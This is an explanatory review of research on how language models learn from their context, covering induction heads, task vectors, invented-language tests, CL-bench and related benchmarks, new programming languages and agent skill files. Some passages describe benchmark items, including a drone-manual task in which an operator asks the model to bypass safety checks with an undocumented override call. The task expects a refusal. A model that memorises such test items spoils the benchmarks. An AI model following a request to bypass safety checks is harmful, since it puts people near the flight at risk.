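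2. At the second *gorn*, the induction head gives most weight to positions that follow an earlier *gorn*, and so to "lamp".
3. It copies "lamp" forward, which makes "lamp" more likely as the next token.

The model doesn't need to have learned either word during training, so induction heads are a plausible mechanism for looking things up and for some kinds of pattern copying. Pan and colleagues note that researchers have identified them in small and large models. But copying what followed *gorn* earlier can't produce the plural *ogorn* if the page never contains it.

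Other researchers look for a compact record of the whole task. At every layer, a model represents each position in the text as a vector, a long list of numbers. To find a task vector, researchers give the model some examples, such as countries with their capitals, and record the vector at the point where the next answer should begin. They then give the model a new country without any examples and insert the recorded vector at the same point. If the model now answers with the capital, the vector must have carried information about which task to do. Function vectors use the same idea, but researchers build them from the outputs of selected attention heads, averaged over many prompts.

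*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) looks for similar traces when the prompt contains a single example. It pairs Germany with Berlin in the prompt, then tests whether "Berlin" leads the model to represent "capital" internally before it answers for Japan. For film reviews, the corresponding word, "sentiment", did not show up very clearly.

A vector that means "give the capital" doesn't contain the capitals, which come from the weights, so this result fits the selection view well. It is weaker evidence about how models learn an invented language, where the model also needs the vocabulary and rules in its context.

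### A map that the model builds but rarely uses

A model may represent something new from its context and still be unable to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), using maps made of ordinary words. They placed unrelated words on a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid and showed the model a random walk, a long sequence in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. In other tests, the words lay along a line, and the model saw pairs of neighbours. The prompt never showed the map itself.

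In four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, the internal vectors for neighbouring words generally became more alike as the walk went on, and distances between vectors increasingly matched distances on the map. In this sense the models had learned a structure that could not have come from training.

The models then had to use it to apply a rule. After the walk, the prompt included six or ten examples of the rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and the models had to name the partner of a new word. On the smaller grid, they reached only about 40% accuracy, and they did poorly on the other maps too. For rules that move one square, 40% is little better than the 33% that picking a random neighbour from the walk would score.

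When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models scored over 75% on the smaller grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The word vectors also reflected the map less accurately in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned map was largely "inert", meaning that the model had encoded it but could not use it for the new task.

They also tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Some did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given the coordinates, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. Asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. Outsiders can't inspect these models' internal vectors, so the experiment can't show whether they build the same sort of map as the open models.

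Readers of real documents seldom have to infer the structure from a random walk, and a manual would normally include the map. The large gain from stating the coordinates therefore matters more for learning from manuals than the low scores without them. Similarly, with altered arithmetic, a stated rule usually helped more than solved sums.

### From copying to combining

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which copying an example and combining definitions give different answers. A typical prompt defines four endings for made-up words: *-il* for small, *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. It also shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud", which is *zud-or-um*. The model then has to give the form for "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, and copying the ending of the closest example gives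 *wug-or-um*. The words and endings change with every prompt.

The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 open models give to these two answers:

copying share = P(copied answer) / (P(copied answer) + P(correct answer))

Six models had a share of at least 0.70 and mostly copied. Eight had a share of 0.30 or less and mostly combined, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the split. Pythia-12B, an older model with 12 billion weights, had a share of 0.80, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many, had 0.09. When the models had to write the answer instead of choosing from options, Qwen3-8B was right 93% of the time, and no Pythia model was right more than 5% of the time.

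To see what controlled the answer, the team blocked the models' attention to selected words in the prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the ending of the closest example switched the model's preference from the copied answer to the correct one. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the word "many" in the question switched the preference from the correct answer to the copied one.

The developers of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, released copies saved at many points during its training. Yang and colleagues used these to find out when each ability appeared:

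| What the model does | Tokens of training |
|---|---|
| Gives the right first ending on its own, 70% of the time | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt, 50% of the time | 224 billion |
| Gives the right second ending on its own, 70% of the time | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the question than on the closest example | 336 to 630 billion |
| Picks the missing combination more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
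| Writes the missing combination, 15% of the time | 3.6 trillion |

The model could handle each ending separately long before it could combine them in a new way. Several other models also came to depend on the question before their accuracy rose. However, the order in the table doesn't always hold. With short codes in place of word endings, OLMo-2-7B could write combinations missing from the prompt before it could reliably write the ones in it.

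Further training can speed this up. The team continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that copied, on a mixture in which 3% of the text defined endings and then used them to answer questions. After 50 million tokens, its copying share had fallen from 0.82 to almost zero, and it wrote the missing form 56% of the time. Training on real passages that only define a term and use it later didn't have this effect. Suppressing the attention heads that favour copying didn't help an even smaller version write the correct answer either.

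That practice transferred poorly. Similar training brought five larger models to nearly perfect scores on the endings task, but did not reliably improve them on other tests of combining instructions. Exercises built from real documents made SmolLM2-1.7B up to 17.6 points better at following new meanings for category labels, but left its score on the endings task unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore regard in-context learning as several abilities that develop separately. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already found that recognising tasks and learning new ones compete during training, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger.

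### New combinations of old operations

These experiments suggest that the skills a model most easily learns from a document are new combinations of operations it already has. To form *ogorn*, the model needs only operations that training on ordinary text can teach, such as looking up a word and adding a letter, and the page only has to state when to use them. Xie and colleagues raised the similar possibility that a model could handle some unfamiliar tasks by applying general operations, such as copying and reordering, to new content. GPT-5 did something like this when it put words into an unusual order according to a grammar it had just read.

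A model that has the separate operations may still not be able to combine them. OLMo-2-7B took trillions more tokens of training to reach that stage, and GPT-4o-mini mostly failed when a sentence in an invented language needed several rules at once. A procedure that needs an operation the model lacks should be harder still, unless the document breaks it down into steps the model can already do.

This conclusion is an inference from artificial tasks, and the evidence is uneven across models. Models of 2 to 13 billion weights clearly combine new definitions, and the reversed-label results extend to much larger models. The direct evidence for gradient descent comes from small transformers trained for the purpose. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the experiments show only which answers the models give, and their written reasoning may let them combine steps in ways that smaller models can't. In Lepori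 and colleagues' tests, restricting that reasoning often lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but removing it sometimes raised those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

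## Manuals, rule books and procedures tested by written answers

A manual contains far more than four word endings, and its reader seldom knows in advance which rules a task will require. Since early 2026, several benchmarks have tested models by having them read a manual, a rule book or a set of data and write an answer to a task about it. A second model checks the answer against a list of requirements. The best known is CL-bench, which Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026.

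GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of CL-bench, the highest score found in a search, when Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had it write out the document's rules before answering and check its draft against them, as described in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. It solved 22.6% without these steps. Scores for newer models come from related benchmarks. *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses chat histories, notes and activity logs, reports 19.3% for GPT-5.4, 17.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *MMCL-Bench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) put the rules and procedures into images. GPT-5.4 solved 26.5% of those tasks, or 31.4% when it ran as an agent that could recheck the material. Epoch AI takes its CL-bench results from a public leaderboard, but a search found no scores for the leading models of autumn 2026.

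### How CL-bench is built

CL-bench has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, with up to 12 tasks per context. The average input is about 10,400 tokens, or some 7,000 words, and the longest is 65,000 tokens. About half of the tasks come in sequences, where a later task depends on the solution to an earlier one. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each context, including its tasks and requirements.

The content is new in the three ways described earlier. Some is invented, such as a programming language with its own syntax and the laws and court precedents of a fictional country. Some is real material that the specialists altered, for example by changing a historical event or a scientific definition. The rest is obscure or recent, and includes new research and the manuals of newly released products. Altered content is demanding because the model must set aside what it learned in training, as with the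 changed rules of arithmetic in MatheMagic. Recent content may not stay new for long, since a manual from 2025 may be in the training data of a model from late 2026. CL-bench itself may also be in that data, because it is public.

When Dou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without the documents, it solved 0.9% of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, so recall can explain very few complete solutions. But counting only complete solutions can understate what a model already knows. In a 24-task part of MMCL-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved no tasks without the teaching material, yet it met 41.4% of the individual requirements, compared with 79.3% when it had the material.

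### Results by type of material

Dou and colleagues tested ten models from 2025. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5.1 but scored only 18.1%. The results depend on what the material contains:

| Material | Tasks | Requirements per task | Average solve rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as fictional laws or new financial instruments | 663 | 16.7 | 18% | 14–25% |
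| Rule systems, such as a new game or a technical standard | 566 | 14.6 | 17% | 14–24% |
| Procedures, such as product manuals and workflows | 471 | 20.1 | 19% | 14–24% |
| Experimental data, observations and simulations | 199 | 13.7 | 12% | 8–18% |

Models did about as well on procedures as on rules and specialist knowledge, although the procedural tasks have the most requirements.

Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to induction, because the model has to work out a law that the material does not state. That would fit the results with altered arithmetic, where most models did better with a stated rule than with hundreds of solved sums. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall score, and only 16.8% of those based on observations. Most models scored below 11% on simulations. A simulation tests whether a model can keep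 track of a changing situation as much as whether it can infer a law, so induction may not be the main difficulty.

There are similar gaps within the other categories. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models solved less than 15% of those on invented mathematics. Models also did much worse on legal advice than on legal rules, with Qwen 3 Max scoring more than 25 points lower. Dou and colleagues explain that the rules resemble a reference manual, where the model has to find and apply an explicit provision, whereas giving advice involves identifying the parties, weighing evidence and reaching a judgment. Scores on legal rules therefore probably depend more on looking things up than scores on legal advice do.

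### A drone manual

One task uses software documentation from a drone delivery company called SkyNet Logistics, covering navigation, payloads and safety. The model must turn an operator's requests into program-like instructions, using only functions in the documentation. It must also refuse unsafe requests and offer an alternative that follows the rules.

The operator urgently wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind. The operator tells the model to get past the safety checks by calling `force_launch_override()`, which is not in the documentation. The model should refuse, then write a workflow that includes `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation requires for a legal flight.

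Gemini 3 Pro refused the override because it was undocumented. Its alternative left out the airspace request, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code. It also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met only two of the four requirements, so it scored zero.

The operator had named the override, so the model only needed to check whether the documentation contained it. Nobody had mentioned the airspace request, so to include it, the model had to notice that a rule elsewhere in the manual applied to this flight. There are many chances to miss such a rule in a long procedure.

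Zhong and colleagues found the same difficulty throughout CL-bench. They divided its requirements into those about the answer's content and those about whether the answer follows "local specifications", which are the document's rules on form, order, checks or required actions. At least 55% of all requirements concern local specifications, 23% concern content, and the team's two classifiers disagreed about the rest. A reader could infer only 23% of the specifications from the user's question, but could trace 95.5% of them to the context.

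Most of the specifications go beyond formatting. About 43% concern validation checks and special cases, 15% are prohibitions, 13% concern the order of steps, 3% exact wording and 1% tone. They are about as hard to meet as requirements overall. Averaging the pass rates in the paper gives about 77% for specifications and 76% for all requirements. Specifications account for many failures mainly because there are so many of them.

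### What all-or-nothing scoring does

The earlier calculation of a solve rate, which treats a task's requirements as independent, also works backwards. If p is the chance of meeting each one, GPT-5.1's 23.7% and the average of 16.6 requirements per task give

p = 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.92

so a model could fail three-quarters of the tasks while meeting 92% of the requirements.

The requirements are not independent, though, so the true figure is lower. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of the requirements and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If the requirements were independent, a model that met 76% of them would solve about 1% of the tasks. The misses must therefore cluster in some tasks, as they would if a model that misunderstands a document gets many things wrong at once. Tasks also differ in how many requirements they have, up to 114, and those with fewer are easier to solve.

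The figures from Zhong and colleagues only partly support their description of most failures as near misses. GPT-5.1 failed roughly 1,470 tasks, 281 of them (about one in five) by a single requirement. Their averages imply that a failed answer met about 64% of its requirements. Similarly, in CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4's score would rise from 19% to about 77% if answers had to meet only 60% of the requirements.

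How much a near miss matters depends on what is missing. A workflow fails if the drone takes off without airspace clearance, however good the rest is, but a user may not care about a missing label. Someone who knows the field a little could also spot the gap in an answer and ask the model to fill it, so a low solve rate is weak support for arguing that a model is unable to do a task.

### Ignored or misused

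Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error. An answer that ignores the context leaves out a fact or rule it needed. An answer that misuses the context refers to the material but misreads it or combines its parts wrongly. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55% ignored the context, 62% misused it, 35% broke a formatting instruction, and 1% were refusals. These figures add up to more than 100% because the same answer can both ignore and misuse the context.

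Stronger models ignored less, with the share ranging from 55% for GPT-5.1 to 66% for the weakest models. Misuse stayed between 60% and 66% for all ten models. If these labels are accurate, better models find more of what they need but are no less likely to misuse it when they fail.

In CL-bench Life, which tested models from 2026, the models ignored something in the context in 35% to 45% of failures and misused something in 76% to 84%. Format errors fell to between 11% and 16%. These changes could come from better models or from the different material.

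Giving a model more time to reason helped a little. GPT-5.1 rose from 21.2% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.7% at its highest. Kimi K2 gained the most, 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing or got worse on several kinds of task. On CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 rose from roughly 15% to 22% but used many more reasoning tokens.

### Longer documents

All the models in Dou and colleagues' study did worse with longer contexts. Most solved about 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of the tasks.

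Those figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives different lengths. There, Claude Opus 4.5 falls by more than 20 points between contexts of up to 15,000 and contexts of more than 120,000. These lengths can't be in tokens if the longest input has 65,000 tokens. The two sets of figures would roughly agree if the larger ones were character counts, at about four characters to a token. If so, performance falls at much shorter lengths than the main text suggests, well within any modern context window.

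Some of the decline probably comes from the type of task. The data and simulation tasks have the lowest scores and the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 for specialist knowledge. In CL-bench Life, GPT-5.4 did best on the longest contexts, solving 23.1% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens. The longest material there is activity records, which include game logs, one of the easiest kinds of material for most models.

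Finding the right passage does not seem to be the main problem either. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve published methods for retrieving passages, reorganising the document or checking the answer. None beat giving GPT-5.1 the whole context by more than a point, and most did worse.

### The grader and the missing human score

GPT-5.1 also grades the answers in CL-bench. It receives the requirements and the answer but not the document. According to Dou and colleagues' instructions for running the test, it grades only the final answer, not the model's reasoning, and an empty answer counts as a failure.

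A model that grades its own answers may score them too highly. Dou and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max also grade answers, and each model's grades matched GPT-5.1's more than 90% of the time. Human annotators checked 100 of GPT-5.1's grades and found over 90% correct.

High agreement is easier to reach when most answers fail. Two graders who each passed 20% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time. *CL-bench Life* also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.77 for three different graders, which is good. The graders disagreed on 5% to 7% of the answers, in a benchmark where models solve about 14% of tasks, so a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is better.

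The strict scoring makes such disagreements worse, because one disputed requirement can change the result for a whole task. In MMCL-Bench, pairs of graders agreed on 91% to 93% of individual requirements but on only 87% to 91% of tasks.

A bigger gap is that nobody has measured how well people do, so we don't know how high a good score would be. Dou and colleagues point out that the experts who wrote the material already know the answers, while other people may lack the background to follow it. One faulty requirement makes a task impossible to solve, so if 1% of requirements were faulty and spread at random, about 15% of tasks would be unsolvable.

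Zhong and colleagues tried to trace the specifications to the context and found only 70 with no basis there, which could spoil at most 70 of the 1,899 tasks. This is reassuring, but a requirement can have a basis in the document and still be ambiguous, and the tracing did not cover the requirements about content. A useful comparison would be an outsider with a few hours to study each manual, like the person who learned Kalamang from the book.

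Tencent also has a commercial interest, because it tests its own models on benchmarks it built. Its page for *Hy3 preview* lists gains on these benchmarks among the model's strengths. The scores do not look slanted, since Hy3 preview came fourth on CL-bench Life with 15.7%, and Dou and colleagues note that they finished the CL-bench data after the release of the Tencent model they tested. Still, Tencent knows best how to train a model for the tests it designed.

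### Writing the rules out first

Two methods raise CL-bench scores by turning the document into explicit rules before the model answers. The original document remains in the context.

In Zhong and colleagues' method, the model reads the context and the task and lists everything a valid answer must do. It then writes a draft, checks it against each item on the list, and fixes what it got wrong. It never has access to the benchmark's own requirements. The list alone raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 26.1%, and checking and fixing the draft brought it to 28.1%. The full method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%.

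The content of the list matters more than the extra computation. When the researchers shuffled the lists between tasks, the score fell below GPT-5.1's score with no list. General self-criticism with the same amount of computation did not help. GPT-5.1's lists covered 94.4% of the specifications in the benchmark's requirements, many of which it failed to follow when it answered directly. As in Lepori and colleagues' experiments with maps of words, a model can take in information from its context and then not use it.

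Part of the gain may be specific to this kind of test. The model saw sample lists from other tasks to learn the style, and these may also have taught it what the graders tend to check.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, condense the document into a sheet of rules and procedures that serves for any task about it, much like the skill files that AI agents load. Their system, Ctx2Skill, improves the sheet through practice:

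1. The model writes five practice tasks about the document, with requirements for each.
2. It attempts them with the document and the current version of the sheet.
3. GPT-5.1 grades the answers.
4. The model looks for patterns in the failures and revises the sheet. It also revises a separate set of instructions for writing practice tasks, so that the next ones are harder.

After five rounds, the system tries every version of the sheet on a small set of hard and easy practice tasks. It keeps the version with the highest product of the two solve rates, so a sheet that does well on the hard tasks but fails the easy ones loses out. These are the solve rates on CL-bench, in percent:

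| Model | Document only | Sheet written in one go | Sheet after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1 | 22.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.4 |

A sheet written in one go adds only about a point, less than Zhong and colleagues gained from their lists, possibly because their lists address the task at hand, while a sheet has to cover every task in advance. The model appears to learn from practice which parts of the document it gets wrong. For GPT-4.1, most of the gain came from the first round, which took it to 15.9%. Always using the sheet from the fifth round gave only 14.7%, because the practice tasks had become more extreme and the sheet had filled up with rules for unusual cases.

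The system works through 25 invented tasks per document to prepare for about four real ones, so practice takes a lot of computation. But the sheets can be reused, even by another model. GPT-4.1 reached 16.1% with sheets written by GPT-5.1, almost as much as with its own, while GPT-4.1's sheets raised GPT-5.1 to only 23.1%. A strong model can thus prepare a difficult manual for a weaker one, and a test that gives the weaker model only the original manual won't measure this benefit.

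### Untidy everyday material

*CL-bench Life* uses records from daily life instead of manuals. It has 405 contexts with one task each, and the tasks have an average of 13.2 requirements. In one context, the members of a book club plan a dinner in a long group chat and keep changing their minds. The model has to work out the final date and place, who is coming and who organised it. GPT-5.4's solve rate fell from 19.3% to 1.7% without the context.

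The ten models averaged 13.8%. Group conversations and game logs were the easiest, with top scores of 30% and 34%. Records that people keep about themselves, such as workout logs, were the hardest, and no model scored above 10.4% on them. In group conversations, the most common mistake was confusing people's roles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, identified the woman who had set up a work channel as the senior member of the team, although a colleague made the final decisions.

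These tasks mostly involve piecing together scattered facts, so they are weaker evidence about learning a procedure, but one finding probably applies to manuals too. Five models repeatedly attempted a sample of 50 tasks. The chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose only slowly after eight attempts, while the chance that every attempt succeeded dropped sharply. The models solved many tasks on one attempt and failed them on another, so a single success doesn't show that a model has mastered the material.

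### Rules and procedures in pictures

Many real manuals explain procedures with diagrams and few words. Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the model learns from images, screenshots, illustrated manuals or videos and then applies what it learned to a new picture. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but only with extended reasoning. Without it, the model scored 14.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on procedures, with 25.0%. In *CLBench-V*, a larger benchmark that also combines text and images, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 overall.

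To find out whether GPT-5.4 failed at learning or at seeing, the researchers took 24 tasks that they could also express in words:

| What GPT-5.4 receives | Tasks solved | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| The test case alone | 0% | 41.4% |
| Teaching material and test case as images | 37.5% | 79.3% |
| The same, with the test case also described in text | 62.5% | 85.0% |
| The same, with the teaching material also in text | 75.0% | 89.3% |
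| Text only | 75.0% | 87.1% |

When it had only the pictures, GPT-5.4 failed half of the tasks it could solve from text. The 75% is also about three times the best scores on CL-bench, although the scoring is just as strict. The comparison is loose, because there are only 24 tasks and most are artificial. But the researchers had edited the text to contain the relevant rules and little else. GPT-5.4 could evidently learn a new rule from an explanation fairly reliably once someone else had extracted the rule.

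Nobody did that work for the assembly manuals, which were the hardest material in the benchmark, with an average solve rate of 4.2%. The model sees a half-built object and has to work out which step the build has reached. Telling GPT-5.4 the right page raised the share of requirements it met from 59.0% to 70.5%, but it still solved none of the tasks. In one case it found the right stage of the build and the right group of parts, but confused the step already finished with the next one.

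## Unfamiliar tools and skill files tested by running the result

Researchers can score a program that a model has written by running it and checking its output, so they don't need another model to judge the answer. An agent, a model that can use tools and work in several steps, can also run the program itself, read the error message and try again. It then learns from trial and error as well as from the document, and a good experiment has to separate the two effects.

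### A programming language from its documentation

Huawei released the programming language Cangjie in June 2024, so models from 2025 had seen little code in it. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked three of these models to solve 155 short programming exercises in Cangjie and to translate 165 Java programs into it. A solution counted only if it passed all of its hidden tests.

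The models either had no documentation, received passages found by one search of the official documentation, could search up to five times, or worked as agents. The agents could browse and search the documentation, run pieces of code and try their solutions on a few public tests, for up to 15 turns. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model and task | No documentation | One search | Up to five searches | Agent |
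|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, exercises | 3.2 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max, exercises | 7.7 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exercises | 45.2 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, translation | 0 | 29.1 | 41.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-Max, translation | 0 | 23.0 | 40.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, translation | 33.9 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 76.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max could not translate a single program unaided, so their gains from searching must come almost entirely from the documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better unaided than either of them, perhaps because it had seen some Cangjie in training or guessed well from similar languages.

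Shen and colleagues adapted the exercises from HumanEval, a set of Python problems published in 2021. Models are good at such problems, and they used the documentation to learn how to write a familiar kind of solution in an unfamiliar notation.

The agent also relied on running its code. When the researchers removed its tools for running and testing code, the share of exercises it solved fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, about the same as Qwen3-Max with five searches. A test that gives a model a manual but no way to try things out would not measure that 20-point gain.

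Documentation helped much less with Form, a language that particle physicists have used since the 1980s for very long algebraic calculations. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested models on 100 open-ended tasks, with one attempt at each. Without documentation, no model wrote a program that ran. Several large open models were also tested with the first 6,000 characters (roughly a thousand words) of a syntax guide. The best of them got 5.6% right on the 89 tasks whose output can be checked exactly.

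A model with eight billion weights got 18.0% without the guide, after about 35 minutes of fine-tuning on 4,633 examples with one graphics processor. But a thousand-word guide can't cover a whole language, and the models had no chance to correct their mistakes. The comparison also left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The training examples show how much checking the work can matter. DeepSeek-V4 Flash wrote no working programs for a set of 44 tutorial tasks when it had no documentation and one attempt at each. The same model wrote the candidate programs for training, including about 10,000 for the largest category. Form ran each one, and 2,465 passed all the checks.

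### Software libraries and the value of examples

A software library is a collection of ready-made functions, and its documentation describes what each one does. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tests whether models can use functions they are unlikely to have seen in training. In one condition, the prompt included the documentation for exactly the functions the task needed, so the model did not have to search for it.

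The gains were small. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 30.0% to 39.0% for DeepSeek-V3, from 35.9% to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 8.1% to 13.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most failures came from misusing functions documented in the prompt.

In a similar test, *Learning from Execution* (2026) reports that every model scored below 60% even with exactly the right documentation. Some models called functions that did not exist. One program used `ndx.average`, which was not in the supplied documentation. The model may have borrowed the name from the popular library NumPy, which has an `average` function. Other programs passed data between functions incorrectly or took an approach that could not solve the task.

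Code examples seem to help more than descriptions. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested four models on Polars, a library for handling tables of data. The models solved 21% of the tasks without documentation and 43% with it, but only 28% with the code examples removed. About 70% of the gain depended on the examples, much as the parallel sentences in the Kalamang grammar helped more than the prose. However, the researchers had written the tasks from example code in the documentation, so the examples may have been unusually close to what the tasks required.

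### What a skill file contains

Documentation describes what a tool can do, while a skill file explains how to do a kind of job. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's skill as having four parts: a condition for when to use it, a procedure, a condition for when to stop, and a name and format for calling it. The paper distinguishes a skill from a tool, which performs a single operation, and from a plan, which an agent makes for one task and then discards.

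In practice, a skill file is a folder built around a document called `SKILL.md`. The document starts with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference texts. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe how an agent loads it in stages:

1. The agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill.
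2. If a skill looks useful for the task, the agent reads its full instructions.
3. It opens the reference texts or runs the scripts when it needs them.

This saves space in the context window, but an agent that misjudges the description will never read the instructions.

Most public skill files are short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sample of about 767,000, the median `SKILL.md` had about 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the folders contained only that file.

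### Agents with and without the files

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure whether skill files help. In each task, an agent does a job on a computer, such as using river data to find places at risk of flooding, and a program checks the result. The files must cover a class of tasks and may not contain the solution to the task being tested.

The benchmark's figures differ between versions. The first, from February 2026, covered 84 tasks and seven configurations, meaning combinations of a model and the program that runs it as an agent. The files raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points. The latest version has 87 tasks and 18 configurations, each run three times per task with the files and three times without. The average gain is almost the same, at 16.6 points, although the models are newer. These are some of the latest pass rates:

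| Model and agent program | Without files | With files | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 |
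| Average of all 18 | 33.9 | 50.5 | 16.6 |

The weakest model gained least, perhaps because it could not carry out the procedures in the files. But MiniMax M2.7 with the files did better than GLM 5.1 without them, so a good file can make up for some difference in ability. The gain also depends on the agent program. Claude Opus 4.7 gained seven points more in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the open-source OpenHands.

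These gains are probably larger than most users would see. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with the files than without, and reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. Li and colleagues also rated the files higher for quality than public skill files in general, with an average of 10.1 out of 12 compared with 6.2.

### Where the files help most

In the February version, the gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. The latest version groups the tasks into eight fields. Tao and colleagues used 83 of those tasks to test GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and found that human-written files added 1.4 points in office work, 7.1 in software engineering and 18.2 in industrial systems. Each field had only 5 to 14 tasks, so a single task can change these figures a lot. Still, it makes sense that files would help little with programming,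 which models' training already covers extensively.

Single tasks show much larger gains. On a task that involved identifying flood-risk stations, agents without a skill file almost always failed because they made up their own statistical methods. A file that named the standard method in the United States, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the functions for calculating it raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5%. On a task about investment funds' filings with the US financial regulator, a file that explained where to find the filings and how to compare them raised the pass rate from zero to 68.5%.

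### Long files and harmful instructions

Li and colleagues found that tasks with shorter instructions gained more. They grouped the tasks by the total length of their `SKILL.md` documents:

| Length of instructions | Gain | Without files | With files | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 19.0 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 22 |
| Medium | 21.5 | 19.8 | 41.2 | 22 |
| Long | 14.5 | 39.3 | 53.8 | 38 |
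| Very long | 0.7 | 39.3 | 40.0 | 5 |

Tasks with one to three skill files gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues conclude that focused procedures work better than exhaustive documentation. That agrees with the grammar experiments in which GPT-4o did better with one relevant explanation than with a whole collection. But this compares different tasks, not short and long files for the same task. A complicated task may need a long file and also be harder to improve on, and the group with the longest files has only five tasks.

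On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files than without them. The researchers compared runs of these tasks and found three recurring problems:

- The file recommended a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked, as in a task on adaptive cruise control.
- Its general recipe replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen itself. This happened when agents had to schedule exams.
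- It told the agent to use a tool that the agent could not fix when something went wrong.

The losses were small, though. The two largest were 7.4 points, a difference of four runs out of the 54 that all the configurations together made on each task per condition. Some of the smaller losses are a difference of a single run. Chance could explain several of them, so the files may really harm fewer than 13 tasks. But harm may be more common outside the benchmark, where files are worse and agents may load the wrong one.

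### Files that models write

The February version of SkillsBench also had five configurations write down the relevant procedures before starting each task. On average, they scored 1.3 points lower than with no files. Li and colleagues concluded that models could not reliably write the guidance they benefit from.

The latest version tests this differently. One session writes the files and a new session uses them, and the losses are larger:

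| Configuration | No files | Files by the model | Files by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Bad advice explains only part of this. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the files. Unopened files can't mislead an agent, so much of the loss in those two configurations remains unexplained. In Claude Code, writing the files sometimes took time the agent needed for the task.

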